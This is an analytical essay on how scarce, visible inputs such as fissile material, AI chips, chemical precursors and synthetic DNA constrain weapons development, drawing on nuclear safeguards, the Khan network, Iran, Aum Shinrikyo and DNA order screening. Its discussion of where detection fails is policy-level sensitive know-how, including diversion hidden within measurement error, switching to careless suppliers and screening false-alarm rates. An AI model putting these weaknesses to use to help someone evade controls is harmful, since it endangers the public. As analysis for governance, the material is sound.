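# Scarce and Visible Physical Inputs as a Check on Concentrated Power

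## How can the need for a physical input limit dangerous action?

Besides intent and knowledge, some harmful acts require physical inputs, which are materials, machines, components or production facilities that an action cannot do without. Building a nuclear weapon requires enriched uranium or plutonium, training a leading AI model requires thousands of specialised chips, and equipping an army requires factories. When an input is hard to get and hard to hide, others may refuse to supply it to a person, company or state that wants it, or may notice the attempt to get it and intervene. The need for the input then acts as a check on misuse, meaning the deliberate use of a capability to cause serious harm or to seize power unlawfully. It can also check concentrated power, the ability of one person or a small group to act on a large scale without the consent of others.

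Governments already rely on this check when they license exports, inspect nuclear plants or restrict the trade in certain chemicals. One reason is that objects are easier to withhold than ideas. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a paper on regulating AI through its hardware, contrasts chips with algorithms. Whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, if necessary by unplugging it, and two users cannot use the same computing power at the same time. But anyone can copy a published algorithm at almost no cost, and the US government failed when it tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s.

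### The five links

The check works only as a chain, and five things have to be true together:

1. The action needs the input.
2. Nothing else can take the input's place.
3. Few sources supply it.
4. Acquiring it leaves signs, such as an order, a shipment or a large building.
5. Someone who sees the signs can act on them, and will.

A stage of supply with so few sources that whoever controls it can refuse or watch access is a chokepoint.

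A bomb plot in Texas shows how the chain can work. In December 2010 Khalid Aldawsari, a student in Lubbock, bought two chemicals for an explosive and nobody intervened. He was caught after he ordered another ingredient. On 1 February 2011 the supplier reported the order to the FBI, and the freight company that was to hold the parcel for him called the police, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Saudi Student Sentenced to Life in Prison* (2012). The order was worth $435, and federal agents had traced him within weeks, as Lincoln Daily News (2012) reported. The US Attorney said that he "may well have gone undetected" had private citizens not paid attention. This is a prosecutor's account of a success, and nobody publishes a list of the buyers who went unnoticed, so the case doesn't show how often the chain works.

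Any one of the links can also give way while the others hold.

People may need less of a physical input than it seems. Training a large AI model takes a conspicuous amount of hardware, but someone who steals the finished model can run a copy on relatively little.

A separate weakness is that an attacker may be able to use a different input. On 22 July 2011, Anders Behring Breivik killed 77 people in Norway by setting off a bomb in Oslo and then shooting people on the island of Utøya. Rules on explosive chemicals, however strict, would not have restricted the guns he used in the second attack.

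An input may have too many sources for one careful seller to be a chokepoint, since a buyer can turn to a careless one. When the questions about his order became a nuisance, Aldawsari cancelled it and ordered the substance from another company. He also e-mailed himself instructions for making it.

Signs can be faked or suppressed. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear plants to check that material stays in peaceful use, lists ways an operator might do this in its safeguards glossary, including falsifying records, replacing fuel assemblies with dummies, and borrowing material from another plant while inspectors are on site.

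The last link, response, failed in Norway before the Oslo bomb. Norwegian customs was taking part in Global Shield, a project in which more than 70 countries monitored the trade in chemicals used for explosives. On 3 December 2010, it e-mailed the Police Security Service (PST) about a man who had imported a monitored substance from a Polish firm. It attached a record of 63 payments to the same firm by 41 people, including Breivik. PST later reviewed its handling of the tip and found that staff had looked up the importer in the intelligence register the day customs sent the e-mail, but that nobody had looked up the 41 names before the attack. A case officer had closed the file on 5 May 2011 with a code meaning no action.

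PST publicly defended itself by saying that the purchase was legal and that it had too little information to investigate, CP24 reported. The 22 July Commission, which the Norwegian government appointed to examine the attacks, criticised PST's weak routines for handling tips and thought that PST could have become aware of Breivik with better ones. But it found no grounds for saying that PST could and should have averted the attacks. That caution seems right, because a payment to a chemical firm is weak evidence of a planned attack, and when customs had sent a list of eight importers two months earlier, PST checked its register for all eight and found none.

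The commission also found an oddity in the law, which required stronger suspicion for a Norwegian customs officer to tell PST about a disturbing item in someone's luggage than for PST to use listening devices for prevention. Whether a witness "can act" depends partly on what the rules let one office tell another.

### Outsiders, insiders and suppliers

The chain bears very differently on three kinds of actor.

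An outsider has to acquire the input, and so faces every link. Examples of outsiders are Aldawsari and a state without nuclear material that tries to buy some.

An insider, such as the operator of an enrichment plant, the owner of a data centre or a government with an arsenal, already holds the physical input. The insider does not have to buy it, so no seller can refuse and nobody can notice a purchase. Others can detect only the removal or use of the input, and only if somebody is measuring it. The IAEA therefore plans for two patterns of diversion (the movement of a controlled input from its declared use to a forbidden one). In abrupt diversion, the holder takes enough for a weapon at once. In protracted diversion, the holder takes small amounts that add up to enough for a weapon over an accounting period.

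The arrangement depends on the supplier, which can refuse the input to others. But the need for the input restrains the supplier least, since a supplier with stock on hand already has access to it. The supplier can also supply friends and refuse rivals as easily as it can refuse criminals.

The difference between outsiders and insiders comes from the difference between stock and flow. The stock is the amount of an input that someone already holds, while the flow is the amount made or transferred in a given period. Supply controls, which are rules on who may buy, receive or make an input, act on the flow. If an action needs a quantity Q and the actor already holds S, supply controls can restrict only the remaining Q − S, and they have no effect once S reaches Q. Aldawsari already had two of his chemicals by the time anyone reported him, so it was too late to refuse to sell him those. Monitoring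 requirements, which are duties to report, measure or allow inspection, can also cover a stock. But the authorities learn from them only that the stock exists or has moved, and someone still has to take it away.

The need for other people's cooperation is a separate check from the need for a physical input. A government or company also needs staff, and staff can refuse. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* gives the example of Google employees who protested against Project Maven, a US defence contract, until the company backed out. Google had the chips and materials it needed for that work.

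Employees' ability to refuse and the need for a physical input have different weaknesses as checks. Employees can judge what their work is for and can stop at any stage, but an employer can persuade, frighten or replace them, possibly with AI systems. Persuasion cannot produce enriched uranium, but once someone has the uranium, it works equally well for every purpose. A supplier's refusal has features of both checks, since it is a human decision but is effective only because the buyer lacks the material.

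### The odds of detection, and the time it leaves

How much protection do visible purchases give? A simple model helps here, though it is an illustration and not an estimate for any real input. Suppose that an actor must make n purchases, and that the authorities detect each one independently with probability p. The chance that all of them escape is

(1 − p)^n

If p, the chance of detecting each purchase, is 0.1, a single purchase goes undetected 90% of the time. Seven purchases all go undetected about 48% of the time, and twenty about 12%. So even poor detection is likely to catch at least one purchase if the project needs many, unless p is very low. With p at 0.01, all twenty go undetected 82% of the time.

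Detection also helps only if someone acts on it. If someone acts on only half of the detections, the effective p falls from 0.1 to 0.05, and the chance of getting through twenty purchases triples to about 36%. Any stock the actor already holds also reduces n. If the actor already has enough, n is zero and purchase monitoring can't detect them.

The model's weakest assumption is that each purchase has an independent chance of detection, since one person's purchases for one project are linked. The links can help the buyer. If one seller in ten always reports a suspicious order and the other nine never do, a random order still has a 10% chance of detection. But a buyer who picks a seller at random and places all twenty orders there has a 90% chance of escaping detection, instead of the 12% that independence would imply.

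Multiple purchases can also help the investigator. In Texas, the supplier and the freight company both reported the same order, and even one such report gives the police a reason to examine everything else the buyer has ordered. Purchases that look innocent separately may look alarming together if someone combines the records. Norwegian customs did some of this when it went from one importer to the 41 people who had paid the same firm. Which effect is stronger depends less on the number of purchases than on whether sellers, carriers and police share what they know.

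There is also a condition on time. Detection and response together must take less time than the actor needs to turn the input into the harmful act:

detection time + response time < conversion time

The form in which someone holds a physical input can matter as much as the amount. The IAEA defines conversion time as the time required to turn nuclear material into the metal components of an explosive device. It estimates 7 to 10 days for plutonium or highly enriched uranium already in metal form, and 3 to 12 months for low-enriched uranium. These estimates assume that the necessary facilities exist and that the other parts of the weapon are ready, and they exclude transport and final assembly.

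A paper from the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center on whether inspections achieve timely detection quotes the agency's planning rule that detection time should correspond approximately to conversion time. Read strictly, this rule satisfies only half of the condition, because if the alarm comes just as the metal parts are finished, governments have only the days of transport and assembly in which to respond.

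In Norway the clock was not the problem. More than seven months passed between the customs e-mail and the attack.

### A world where the scarce input disappears

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom used a thought experiment called "easy nukes" to ask what would happen without this check. The physicist Leo Szilard conceived of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, and later work showed that a bomb requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both very difficult and expensive to produce. Bostrom imagines instead that anyone could release the same energy by sending an electric current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass.

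He then considers what a government could try. Secrecy would fail early, because Szilard must either explain the danger to his colleagues, which spreads the knowledge, or keep quiet, in which case they have no reason to stop publishing. If the government banned nuclear physics, some of the excluded physicists would guess why, and scientists abroad would make the same discovery on their own. Restricting the materials would not work either. Civilisation cannot do without metal. The state could ban glassmaking and confiscate window panes, but broken glass would lie about the landscape for a long time, and some people would have hidden batteries before the collectors came. Even if the government stopped all new supply, the existing materials would be enough.

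Bostrom's imaginary bomb still needs physical inputs, but they are neither scarce nor visible, because everyone has glass and buying a battery doesn't reveal a plan to build a bomb. He concludes that restricting materials works very well against some threats but is useless when too much of the economy needs the ingredients, or when they are already everywhere by the time someone has the dangerous idea.

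How bad such a world would be depends on how much harm each weapon could do, as well as how easy it is to make. If a semi-skilled team of five needed a year to build one small nuclear device, Bostrom thinks most cities might survive. If the same team could in a year produce a biological agent able to kill billions, he thinks civilisation would probably last no more than a few years. He finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would commit mass destruction whatever the penalty, or more than 8,000 people in a population of eight billion. His remedy is far stronger policing and surveillance, which would bring serious dangers too.

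In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2023) calculates that the energy in a one-kiloton explosion would cost about $50,000 at ordinary electricity prices. Much of the protection against nuclear weapons therefore lies in the material they require, since energy is not what makes them expensive. Nielsen considers it fortunate that nobody knows an easy way to make the key material and that a treaty controls its distribution.

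He also argues that a shortcut could exist even though no one has stumbled on it yet. Chance explores only a tiny part of what is possible, whereas a person who understands the physics can search in the right place. But he does not treat the bleak view as established. He contrasts it with a "Friendly World Hypothesis", which holds that it is extremely unlikely that any discovery will make the end of civilisation near-inevitable, and he places the plausible positions somewhere between the two.

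The economist Robin Hanson is more sceptical. In a blog reply, also called *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, he objected to the common claim that technology is making it ever easier for small groups to do great damage, because he had not seen a data series showing such a trend for guns, bombs, poison, germs or anything else. He also warned against reasoning about policy from very unlikely extremes. His demand for evidence is fair, although a missing data series is weak evidence that there is no trend. His objection barely weakens the thought experiment, since Bostrom leaves open whether the world is in fact vulnerable, as Hanson acknowledges. "Easy nukes" supports the narrower point that nature, rather than any government, made nuclear bombs hard to build, and that supply controls could not have compensated if nature had made them easy.

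## What has nuclear control shown about scarce material as a check?

Early in 1946, when only the United States had nuclear weapons, the State Department asked five American consultants, including the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, how countries might control atomic energy together. In *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) considered a case similar to Bostrom's thought experiment, seven decades before he proposed it. They wrote that if this energy could come from clay or iron, protection against its misuse would be vastly more difficult. However, uranium was the only natural substance that could sustain a chain reaction. Thorium could help make explosive material, but only with a substantial amount of uranium to start from.

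The document is usually called *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, after Dean Acheson, who headed the committee that commissioned it, and David Lilienthal, who chaired the consultants. The consultants thought that nobody would reproduce the sun's fusion reactions on earth in the foreseeable future, but the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb in 1952. Nuclear weapons still depended on uranium, because a hydrogen bomb needs a fission explosion to set it off.

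*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* warned that scarcity could also create intolerable tension between states as they competed for rich uranium deposits, which are found in fewer places than oil.

### A plan to control the material

Barnard and colleagues unanimously rejected relying on inspection alone to enforce a treaty outlawing the bomb, which was the obvious plan at the time. Peaceful and military work follow the same steps for much of the way from mine to weapon, so an inspector in a lawful plant would often have to guess what its owner meant to do with the product. They cited an estimate that a single diffusion plant, an early type of enrichment factory, would need 300 inspectors, and they doubted that capable people would want such dreary work. They also thought that an agency that only inspected would fall behind the technology and fail to recognise a factory that used an unfamiliar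 principle.

The Acheson-Lilienthal Report proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would own the world's uranium and thorium, the refineries, the enrichment plants and the reactors that make plutonium. Countries and companies could still run safer facilities, such as small research reactors, under licence and with leased material. Any other mine or enrichment plant would be illegal whatever its purpose, so inspectors would not have to judge motives. The report argued that inspectors could detect an illegal operation far more easily than the misuse of a legal one.

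The plan had to give clear danger signals, early enough for other countries to act. Any visible mining or refining outside the Authority would be one signal. The scale of the work would be another, since a secret programme large enough to be a threat would involve so many difficult undertakings that "the fact of this effort should be impossible to hide". Seizure of the Authority's plants would be a third. No guard force could stop a determined host government, so Barnard and colleagues wanted to spread plants and stockpiles among countries. If one country seized its share, the others would still have comparable facilities. They estimated that a country that took the fuel from one of the safer power reactors might need two or three years to make a few weapons from it.

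When Acheson's committee forwarded the plan, it stressed that the plan did not oblige the United States to stop making bombs once the Authority began work. The US government would decide that later. The Soviet Union rejected the version that the United States took to the United Nations that summer, and tested its own bomb in August 1949. Countries eventually adopted an arrangement closer to the one the consultants had distrusted. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, states without nuclear weapons run their own nuclear plants, promise not to build a bomb and accept IAEA inspection.

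### Why fissile material is the bottleneck

About 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope that readily sustains a chain reaction. Enrichment raises that share. *Governability-By-Design* (C.K., 2025), a post on why nuclear weapons turned out to be governable, gives the usual levels as 3–5% for commercial power reactors, up to 20% for research reactors and above roughly 90% for weapons.

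These percentages are a poor guide to the work involved. In 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, 7 are uranium-235. If enrichment loses none of the 7, a plant must remove 965 of the other 993 atoms to reach 20%, but only about 27 more to reach 90%. Atoms removed are not an exact measure of effort, but by published arms-control estimates too, roughly nine-tenths of the enrichment work for weapons-grade uranium is already done at 20%, which is why a stock at 20% or 60% causes such alarm.

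Enriching uranium from 20% to 90% takes less work than reaching 20%. The gap between power-reactor fuel and 20% is therefore more useful for verification than the gap between 20% and 90%, which C.K. treats as the foundation of nuclear verification. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran relied on the lower gap by capping enrichment at 3.67%.

The other main route uses plutonium, which forms inside reactors and which a state has to separate chemically from intensely radioactive fuel. Both routes need special plants, whereas making other warhead parts is harder to distinguish from ordinary industry, as C.K. points out. Inspectors therefore concentrate on the material.

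However, one of the expected signs, high electricity demand, has become less reliable. Barnard and colleagues advised the Authority to monitor electricity demand because the separation plants of 1946 used enormous amounts of power. Gas centrifuges, which later replaced them, use a small fraction of that power and fit into smaller buildings. C.K. still lists "uniquely high energy demands" among the features that make enrichment plants visible from space, but this describes the old diffusion plants much better than centrifuges.

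### How safeguards work

Inspection begins when a state declares to the IAEA what nuclear material it has and provides the design of each plant, including the layout and how material will move through it. Under the original rule, a state normally had to submit the design of a new plant at least 180 days before nuclear material arrived. The current rule, modified Code 3.1, requires the first design information as soon as the state decides to build.

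The next step is accounting. Over each period, the operator and the inspectors compare what should be in the plant with what they measure there:

unaccounted-for material = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock

In a store of sealed fuel rods, the amount of material unaccounted for should be zero. In a plant that handles powders and liquids, it rarely is, because every measurement has an error. If a plant processes 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1%, the uncertainty is 80 kg, and a thief who took small amounts over time could go undetected within that margin.

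Between visits, seals show whether anyone has opened a container, and cameras record movement around it. The IAEA calls the result continuity of knowledge, and it means inspectors do not have to remeasure everything on each visit. During visits, they count items, check the seals, measure samples and swipe surfaces for traces of undeclared work.

To decide how much missing material matters, the IAEA uses the "significant quantity", roughly the amount at which it cannot rule out that someone could make a bomb. For highly enriched uranium (20% or more uranium-235), that is 25 kg of uranium-235. For plutonium it is 8 kg, so the 80 kg of uncertainty in the imaginary plant equals ten significant quantities. The IAEA applies the 8 kg figure to plutonium of almost any isotopic mix, so its rules make almost no allowance for "denaturing", which Barnard and colleagues had hoped would make plutonium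 unsuitable for weapons but still usable as fuel.

The agency has also long used timeliness goals, which are targets for how soon it should detect an abrupt diversion. The table lists these goals beside the agency's estimates of conversion time.

| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly enriched uranium or plutonium, as metal | 25 kg uranium-235 or 8 kg plutonium | 7–10 days | 1 month |
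| The same materials in compounds such as oxides | as above | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same materials in irradiated fuel | as above | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Uranium below 20% | 75 kg uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

On these figures, meeting the goals does not ensure that governments can detect a diversion and respond before conversion is complete. A state that took highly enriched metal just after an inspection could have finished weapon parts about three weeks before the detection deadline. For irradiated fuel and low-enriched uranium, the deadline equals the longest estimated conversion time, which leaves governments no time to respond. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* says the IAEA may even accept longer detection times in a state where it has found no sign of undeclared nuclear work.

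The comparison understates how much warning inspections can give, since a beginner without the other plants and weapon parts would take longer, and inspectors can visit more often than the goals require. But if a state has secretly prepared everything else, regular inspection of the material gives little or no usable warning.

### Iraq, the Khan network and North Korea

During the 1980s, Iraq secretly built a large enrichment programme even though it had joined the NPT and inspectors regularly checked its declared nuclear material. One of its methods was electromagnetic separation, which the United States had used in the Second World War and then largely abandoned as inefficient. Export controls and intelligence agencies focused mainly on newer technology. Inspectors learned the extent of the programme only after Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War gave them much wider access.

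That is a serious failure of detection, and it weakens the 1946 claim that nobody could hide the whole effort. It does not quite refute the claim, because Barnard and colleagues had in mind a world where every national enrichment plant was illegal and an international agency ran the industry. In Iraq, a lawful programme gave the secret one cover. Getting the material still slowed Iraq down. After about a decade of work, it had not enriched enough uranium for a bomb. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, it wanted a bomb quickly and turned to its existing stock of safeguarded research reactor fuel, but war interrupted the attempt.

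The IAEA responded in 1993 by starting Programme 93+2 to check whether declarations were complete as well as correct. This led to the 1997 Model Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information and access to more places. States have to accept it separately.

Abdul Qadeer Khan's network spread the technology for enriching uranium. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked in the Netherlands in the 1970s for a contractor to the enrichment company Urenco and took centrifuge designs home. Pakistan used the technology to make weapons material. From the late 1980s, Khan and his partners also sold designs, parts and whole machines to Iran, Libya and North Korea. They bought components through companies in several countries and had others made in places with weak export controls, including Malaysia. Buyers who could get the means to make centrifuges and enriched uranium this way no longer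 needed an established supplier of either.

The network ran for well over a decade. Western intelligence services eventually penetrated it, and in October 2003 German and Italian authorities intercepted a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya. Libya gave up its programme two months later without having built a working production plant. The need for thousands of precise parts meant that purchases left many signs for investigators to find. But the discovery came too late to keep the designs and some of the machines from Iran and North Korea.

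In North Korea, by contrast, detection worked well. In 1992 North Korea declared a small amount of separated plutonium, and IAEA analysis of samples soon indicated that it had separated plutonium more often than it admitted. It refused a special inspection, but under a 1994 deal with the United States it froze its plutonium production while inspectors watched. The freeze lasted eight years, until the United States accused it of secret uranium enrichment and the deal collapsed. North Korea expelled the inspectors in December 2002, announced its withdrawal from the NPT the next month and tested a bomb in October 2006. By then, other governments had known for about 14 years that something was wrong. They had time to respond, but North Korea could outlast every response they were willing to make.

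### Iran's missing uranium

Iran built up its stock largely in view of inspectors. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) estimates that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60% on 13 June 2025, the day Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kg of it. At 60%, the stock would contain about 265 kg of uranium-235, or ten to eleven significant quantities. That fits the warning by the agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, in Castanet's *UN watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile*, that Iran could make as many as ten bombs if it chose to. He added that this did not mean Iran had one.

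Before Israel and the United States attacked Iran in June 2025, the IAEA inspected Iranian facilities almost daily, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. By the end of that month, the United States had bombed three sites and the agency had withdrawn its inspectors for their safety. Iran then passed a law suspending cooperation with the agency. An agreement in September allowed some visits to undamaged sites, but Iran ended it in November. The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026.

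The IAEA could no longer say how much enriched uranium Iran had, in what form, or where. It did not know the precise location of a fourth declared enrichment plant, at Isfahan, which it had planned to inspect on the day the bombing began. It also could not estimate the number of centrifuges, because in February 2021 Iran had shut it out of the workshops that make them. Satellite photographs showed regular vehicle traffic near the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels where Iran had stored its 20% and 60% uranium, but the IAEA made clear when it requested access that only a visit could verify what was inside.

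The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* says Iran's stock of 60% enriched uranium probably survived the strikes of June 2025. A year later, Grossi said the "widespread impression" was that the stock had stayed near Isfahan, as quoted in The Times of Israel's *UN agency can’t confirm Iran hasn’t diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity*, but an impression gives weaker assurance than a seal.

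In his report of 13 November 2026, Grossi still could not rule out that Iran had diverted nuclear material. Inspectors had visited the Bushehr power plant in September but none of the bombed sites. This lack of access is not evidence of a bomb. The Iranian news site Tabnak, introducing its Persian text of the report in *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026), rightly stressed that an inability to verify does not prove diversion. But 17 months had passed since the attacks began, while the timeliness goal is one month and the estimated conversion time for uranium in this form is a matter of weeks. The strikes may have lengthened the real conversion time by destroying plants that the IAEA's estimate assumes are available, but without access nobody outside Iran can say by how much.

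The IAEA's board referred Iran to the UN Security Council in September 2026. In November the United States, Britain, France and Germany insisted that no state may suspend its safeguards agreement, while Iran, Russia and China replied that full inspections could resume only after attacks and threats ended, as reported in Israel National News' *Iran's enriched uranium raises alarm as Western powers demand inspections*. Iran has a reason to resist that inspectors cannot remove. The Business Times noted that military action had twice followed IAEA findings within 18 months, and Iran accuses its attackers of using the inspectors' authority as cover. Bombing can destroy centrifuges, but in Iran it also ended the daily observation that other governments had relied on to know where the uranium was.

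### Newcomers and established powers

The need for scarce nuclear material has slowed countries seeking a bomb and often exposed their efforts. Iraq and Libya never got one, North Korea took decades, and other governments watched Iran's enrichment for years. Eight decades after the first nuclear explosion, nine states have nuclear weapons, although many more have the scientists and industry to build them. Scarcity doesn't fully explain this, because alliances, treaties and lack of interest also kept many countries from trying. C.K. concedes that the people who built the control system might have found another way if uranium had been harder to govern.

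Control of nuclear material has done little to restrain states that already had weapons. The NPT does not require inspections in the five states it recognises as nuclear powers. They accept inspections under voluntary agreements, and the IAEA's planning under these agreements allows for the possibility that a state will withdraw material from safeguards without telling the agency. These states also have enough material in stock that they need almost no new supply. The United States stopped producing highly enriched uranium for weapons in 1964 and has kept thousands of warheads ever since. Arsenals shrank after the 1980s because the United States and Russia agreed to reduce them and chose to retire weapons, not because either had run short of material.

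### How AI chips differ

AI chips, like fissile material, are hard to make, and C.K. sees another similarity in how few companies build leading AI models. But several differences make the nuclear precedent less encouraging.

AI chips have far more civilian users than highly enriched uranium does. Barnard and colleagues counted uranium's limited commercial use in 1946 as an advantage, and even now few civilian facilities need the highly enriched form. An inspector who finds 25 kg of it in an undeclared building has reason for alarm, whereas a warehouse of AI chips could belong to a bank, a hospital group or a film studio.

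AI chips also go out of date quickly. Uranium-235 has a half-life of about 700 million years, so a state cut off from new supplies keeps nearly all of the material it already has. An AI developer cut off from new chips falls behind its rivals within a few years, so supply controls put pressure on existing chip owners that they don't put on existing uranium owners. But an old chip can still do every calculation it could do when new. If a dangerous task needs a fixed amount of compute (the calculation that AI hardware performs), hardware that was sufficient for it remains sufficient as it ages.

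For inspectors, the most important difference between uranium and chips is that computing leaves no physical trace on the chip. Enrichment changes the uranium itself, and a laboratory can measure the result from a tiny sample. The same processor can run a drug-discovery model and then plan a cyberattack. Inspectors could not tell these uses apart by examining the chip afterwards, so at a data centre they would need records of the computing as well as a count of the machines.

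## Do chemical and biological weapons still require inputs that can be watched?

Chemical and biological weapons both need physical inputs, but most of those inputs are far more ordinary than enriched uranium. A pesticide factory may have much of the equipment that a nerve agent plant needs, and a laboratory that develops a vaccine often keeps the virus that the vaccine targets. An inspector who finds such equipment or viruses learns little about what their owner intends. Controls in both fields therefore depend heavily on amounts, buyers and stated purposes.

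### How governments watch chemicals

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans chemical weapons in its 193 member states. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) checks compliance. The treaty sorts chemicals into three lists, called schedules, largely by how much civilian use they have. The schedules include finished weapon agents and their precursors, the chemicals used to make them.

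| Schedule | What it lists | Main rules |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agents such as sarin and mustard gas, and their closest precursors, with almost no peaceful use | A member state may hold no more than one tonne in total, for research, medical or protective purposes |
| 2 | Chemicals with limited civilian use, such as an ink ingredient that is also a mustard gas precursor | Plants must declare them above thresholds between 1 kg and 1 tonne a year; members may not trade them with non-members |
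| 3 | Chemicals that industry makes in bulk, such as phosgene, a First World War weapon now used to make plastics | Plants must declare production above 30 tonnes a year; inspectors may visit above 200 tonnes |

These thresholds suit the danger the negotiators had in mind, an army that would need tonnes of agent. They are far too high to expose a small group. The 1995 Tokyo subway attack used only a few litres of sarin, and a plant could make many times the amount of a Schedule 3 precursor needed for such an attack without declaring anything.

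Some dangerous chemicals are not on any of the treaty's schedules. Factories produce tens of millions of tonnes of chlorine a year, much of it for plastics and clean water. The treaty still covers chlorine, because it treats any toxic chemical as a weapon if someone intends to harm people with it, but this does not make chlorine easier to monitor. Syria joined the treaty in 2013 and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of declared chemicals. OPCW investigators later concluded that its air force had dropped chlorine on Saraqib and Douma in 2018. Any supply control that denied Syria chlorine would also have denied it water treatment.

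Export licensing adds a second check. In 1984 United Nations investigators confirmed that Iraq was using chemical weapons against Iran. Iraq had bought many of the materials from Western companies through ordinary trade. The Australia Group, an informal arrangement that began the next year, now has 42 member countries and the European Union. Members agree to require export licences for the same precursors and for equipment such as corrosion-resistant reactors. They also tell each other when they refuse a sale, and are supposed to consult the member that refused before approving the same export. This reduces the risk that one member will unknowingly approve a sale another has refused, but it doesn't cover non-members such as China.

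A licence requirement still depends on someone noticing when an exporter ignores it. Between 2014 and 2016, three companies shipped Syria 96 tonnes of a common solvent that is also a sarin ingredient, without the required licences. A Belgian court convicted them in 2019, years after the solvent had arrived.

Control lists also work poorly against chemicals that nobody has listed. Member states added the nerve agents known as Novichoks to the schedules only after attackers used one in Salisbury, England, in 2018. AI might lead to more unlisted agents. WBHM's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows* describes an earlier exercise in which an AI program proposed 40,000 candidate toxic molecules. Nobody made any of them in a laboratory, so the exercise gives little evidence of how many a person could produce. It does show that designing candidates is easy,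 which leaves the materials and the chemistry as the obstacles.

Chemical control has gone further than nuclear control in one respect, because the treaty required every member to destroy its stock, with no exempt class of weapon owners. The United States destroyed the last of its declared weapons in July 2023, completing the destruction of the more than 72,000 tonnes declared worldwide. But inspectors can verify the destruction only of stocks they know about. Britain blamed Russia for the Salisbury attack, which came less than a year after Russia reported that it had finished destroying its chemical weapons. Russia denies responsibility.

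### Aum Shinrikyo had the materials

Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese religious movement behind the Tokyo attack, had about 10,000 members in Japan, a good deal of money and several trained scientists. It set up companies that bought chemicals and equipment openly. These companies looked like ordinary industrial customers, and a seller who became suspicious would have had little law to cite. Japan did not specifically outlaw making and possessing sarin until April 1995, the month after the subway attack.

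After securing its materials, the group built a plant near Mount Fuji to produce sarin by the tonne, but the plant never worked properly. It leaked, and in July 1994 neighbours complained of the smell. Members did make smaller batches in a laboratory. They used one in the city of Matsumoto in June 1994, killing eight people, and another on the Tokyo subway on 20 March 1995, killing at least 13 and sending thousands to hospital. The Tokyo batch was hurried and impure, and the attackers had only a crude way of releasing it. A competent producer who had bought the same materials could have killed many more people.

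The group's biological programme failed. Members tried for years to make and spread botulinum toxin and anthrax, but there is no record that they killed anyone with either. They failed partly because they lacked a necessary input, a suitable strain of anthrax. The anthrax they sprayed from a Tokyo rooftop in 1993 matched a strain that vets use as a vaccine, which cannot cause the disease in the usual way. They also lacked the skill to notice that they had the wrong strain.

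The group's purchases and accidents left signs. In September 1993 Australian customs officers stopped members who had flown in with undeclared chemicals, and a court fined two of them. In November 1994 Japanese police found traces of sarin production in soil near the plant. They planned a raid for 22 March 1995, but the group learned of it and attacked two days earlier. The police had detected sarin production four months before the attack but did not respond in time.

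The difficulty of making a weapon in quantity and spreading it limited the harm Aum Shinrikyo did, even though the group had money, chemists and years to practise. Its history is evidence against the idea that controls on materials limited the harm, because Japan had hardly any for domestic buyers. But one group is weak evidence for a general rule, and another might not waste effort as Aum did.

### A material that reproduces

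Nuclear inspectors can check how many kilograms of material are missing. This kind of accounting makes little sense for a bacterium or virus, because a person with the right skills can grow a large amount from a sample too small to weigh. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 also has no inspectorate.

Insiders are especially hard to restrain by controlling inputs. In 2001 someone posted letters containing anthrax to American politicians and news organisations, and five people died. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a scientist at an Army biodefence laboratory, who died before any trial. A scientific panel later found that the laboratory evidence alone could not settle where the anthrax came from. If the FBI was right, Ivins did not need to order anything that an outside supplier could have refused to sell him.

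An outsider could find some pathogens in nature, while laboratories and culture collections hold others under varying degrees of control. A newer route is to order DNA from companies that assemble the genetic sequence a customer sends them. In 2018 Canadian researchers reported that they had rebuilt horsepox, a relative of smallpox that scientists think is extinct, from mail-order DNA. Locking up samples is therefore no longer enough for every virus. But DNA companies can see which sequence each customer wants, whereas a seller of laboratory glassware can't tell from an order what the customer plans to make.

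### How a DNA company screens an order

Most customers want DNA for research, medicine or industry. Screening tries to find the rare order that could contribute to a weapon, in roughly these steps:

1. The customer submits a sequence, which is a text of genetic letters.
2. Software compares it with a database of "sequences of concern", stretches of genetic code linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins.
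3. If the match is close enough, the software flags the order and a specialist looks at it.
4. The company checks who the customer is, whether the institution is real and whether the stated purpose makes sense.
5. The company then fills the order, asks for more information, refuses it or reports it to the authorities.

*Strengthening global biosecurity for synthetic nucleic acid technology* explains that the comparison covers both the genetic letters and the protein they would produce, because different letters can encode the same protein. Another review, *Beyond sequence similarity*, describes screening as a limited "rule-out test". It can clear an order that resembles nothing on the list, but it is weak at detecting hazards that don't resemble known ones. It also flags harmless genes from regulated organisms.

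Those false alarms matter because attacks are so rare. Suppose a company receives a million orders, ten of them malicious, and its software flags 97% of the malicious orders and 1% of the rest. It will flag about ten malicious orders and 10,000 innocent ones, so only about one flag in a thousand is a real threat. The specialist cannot identify that one from the flags alone and must rely mostly on the customer check, which a customer with a real post at a real laboratory will probably pass.

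### Companies that do not screen, and machines that need no company

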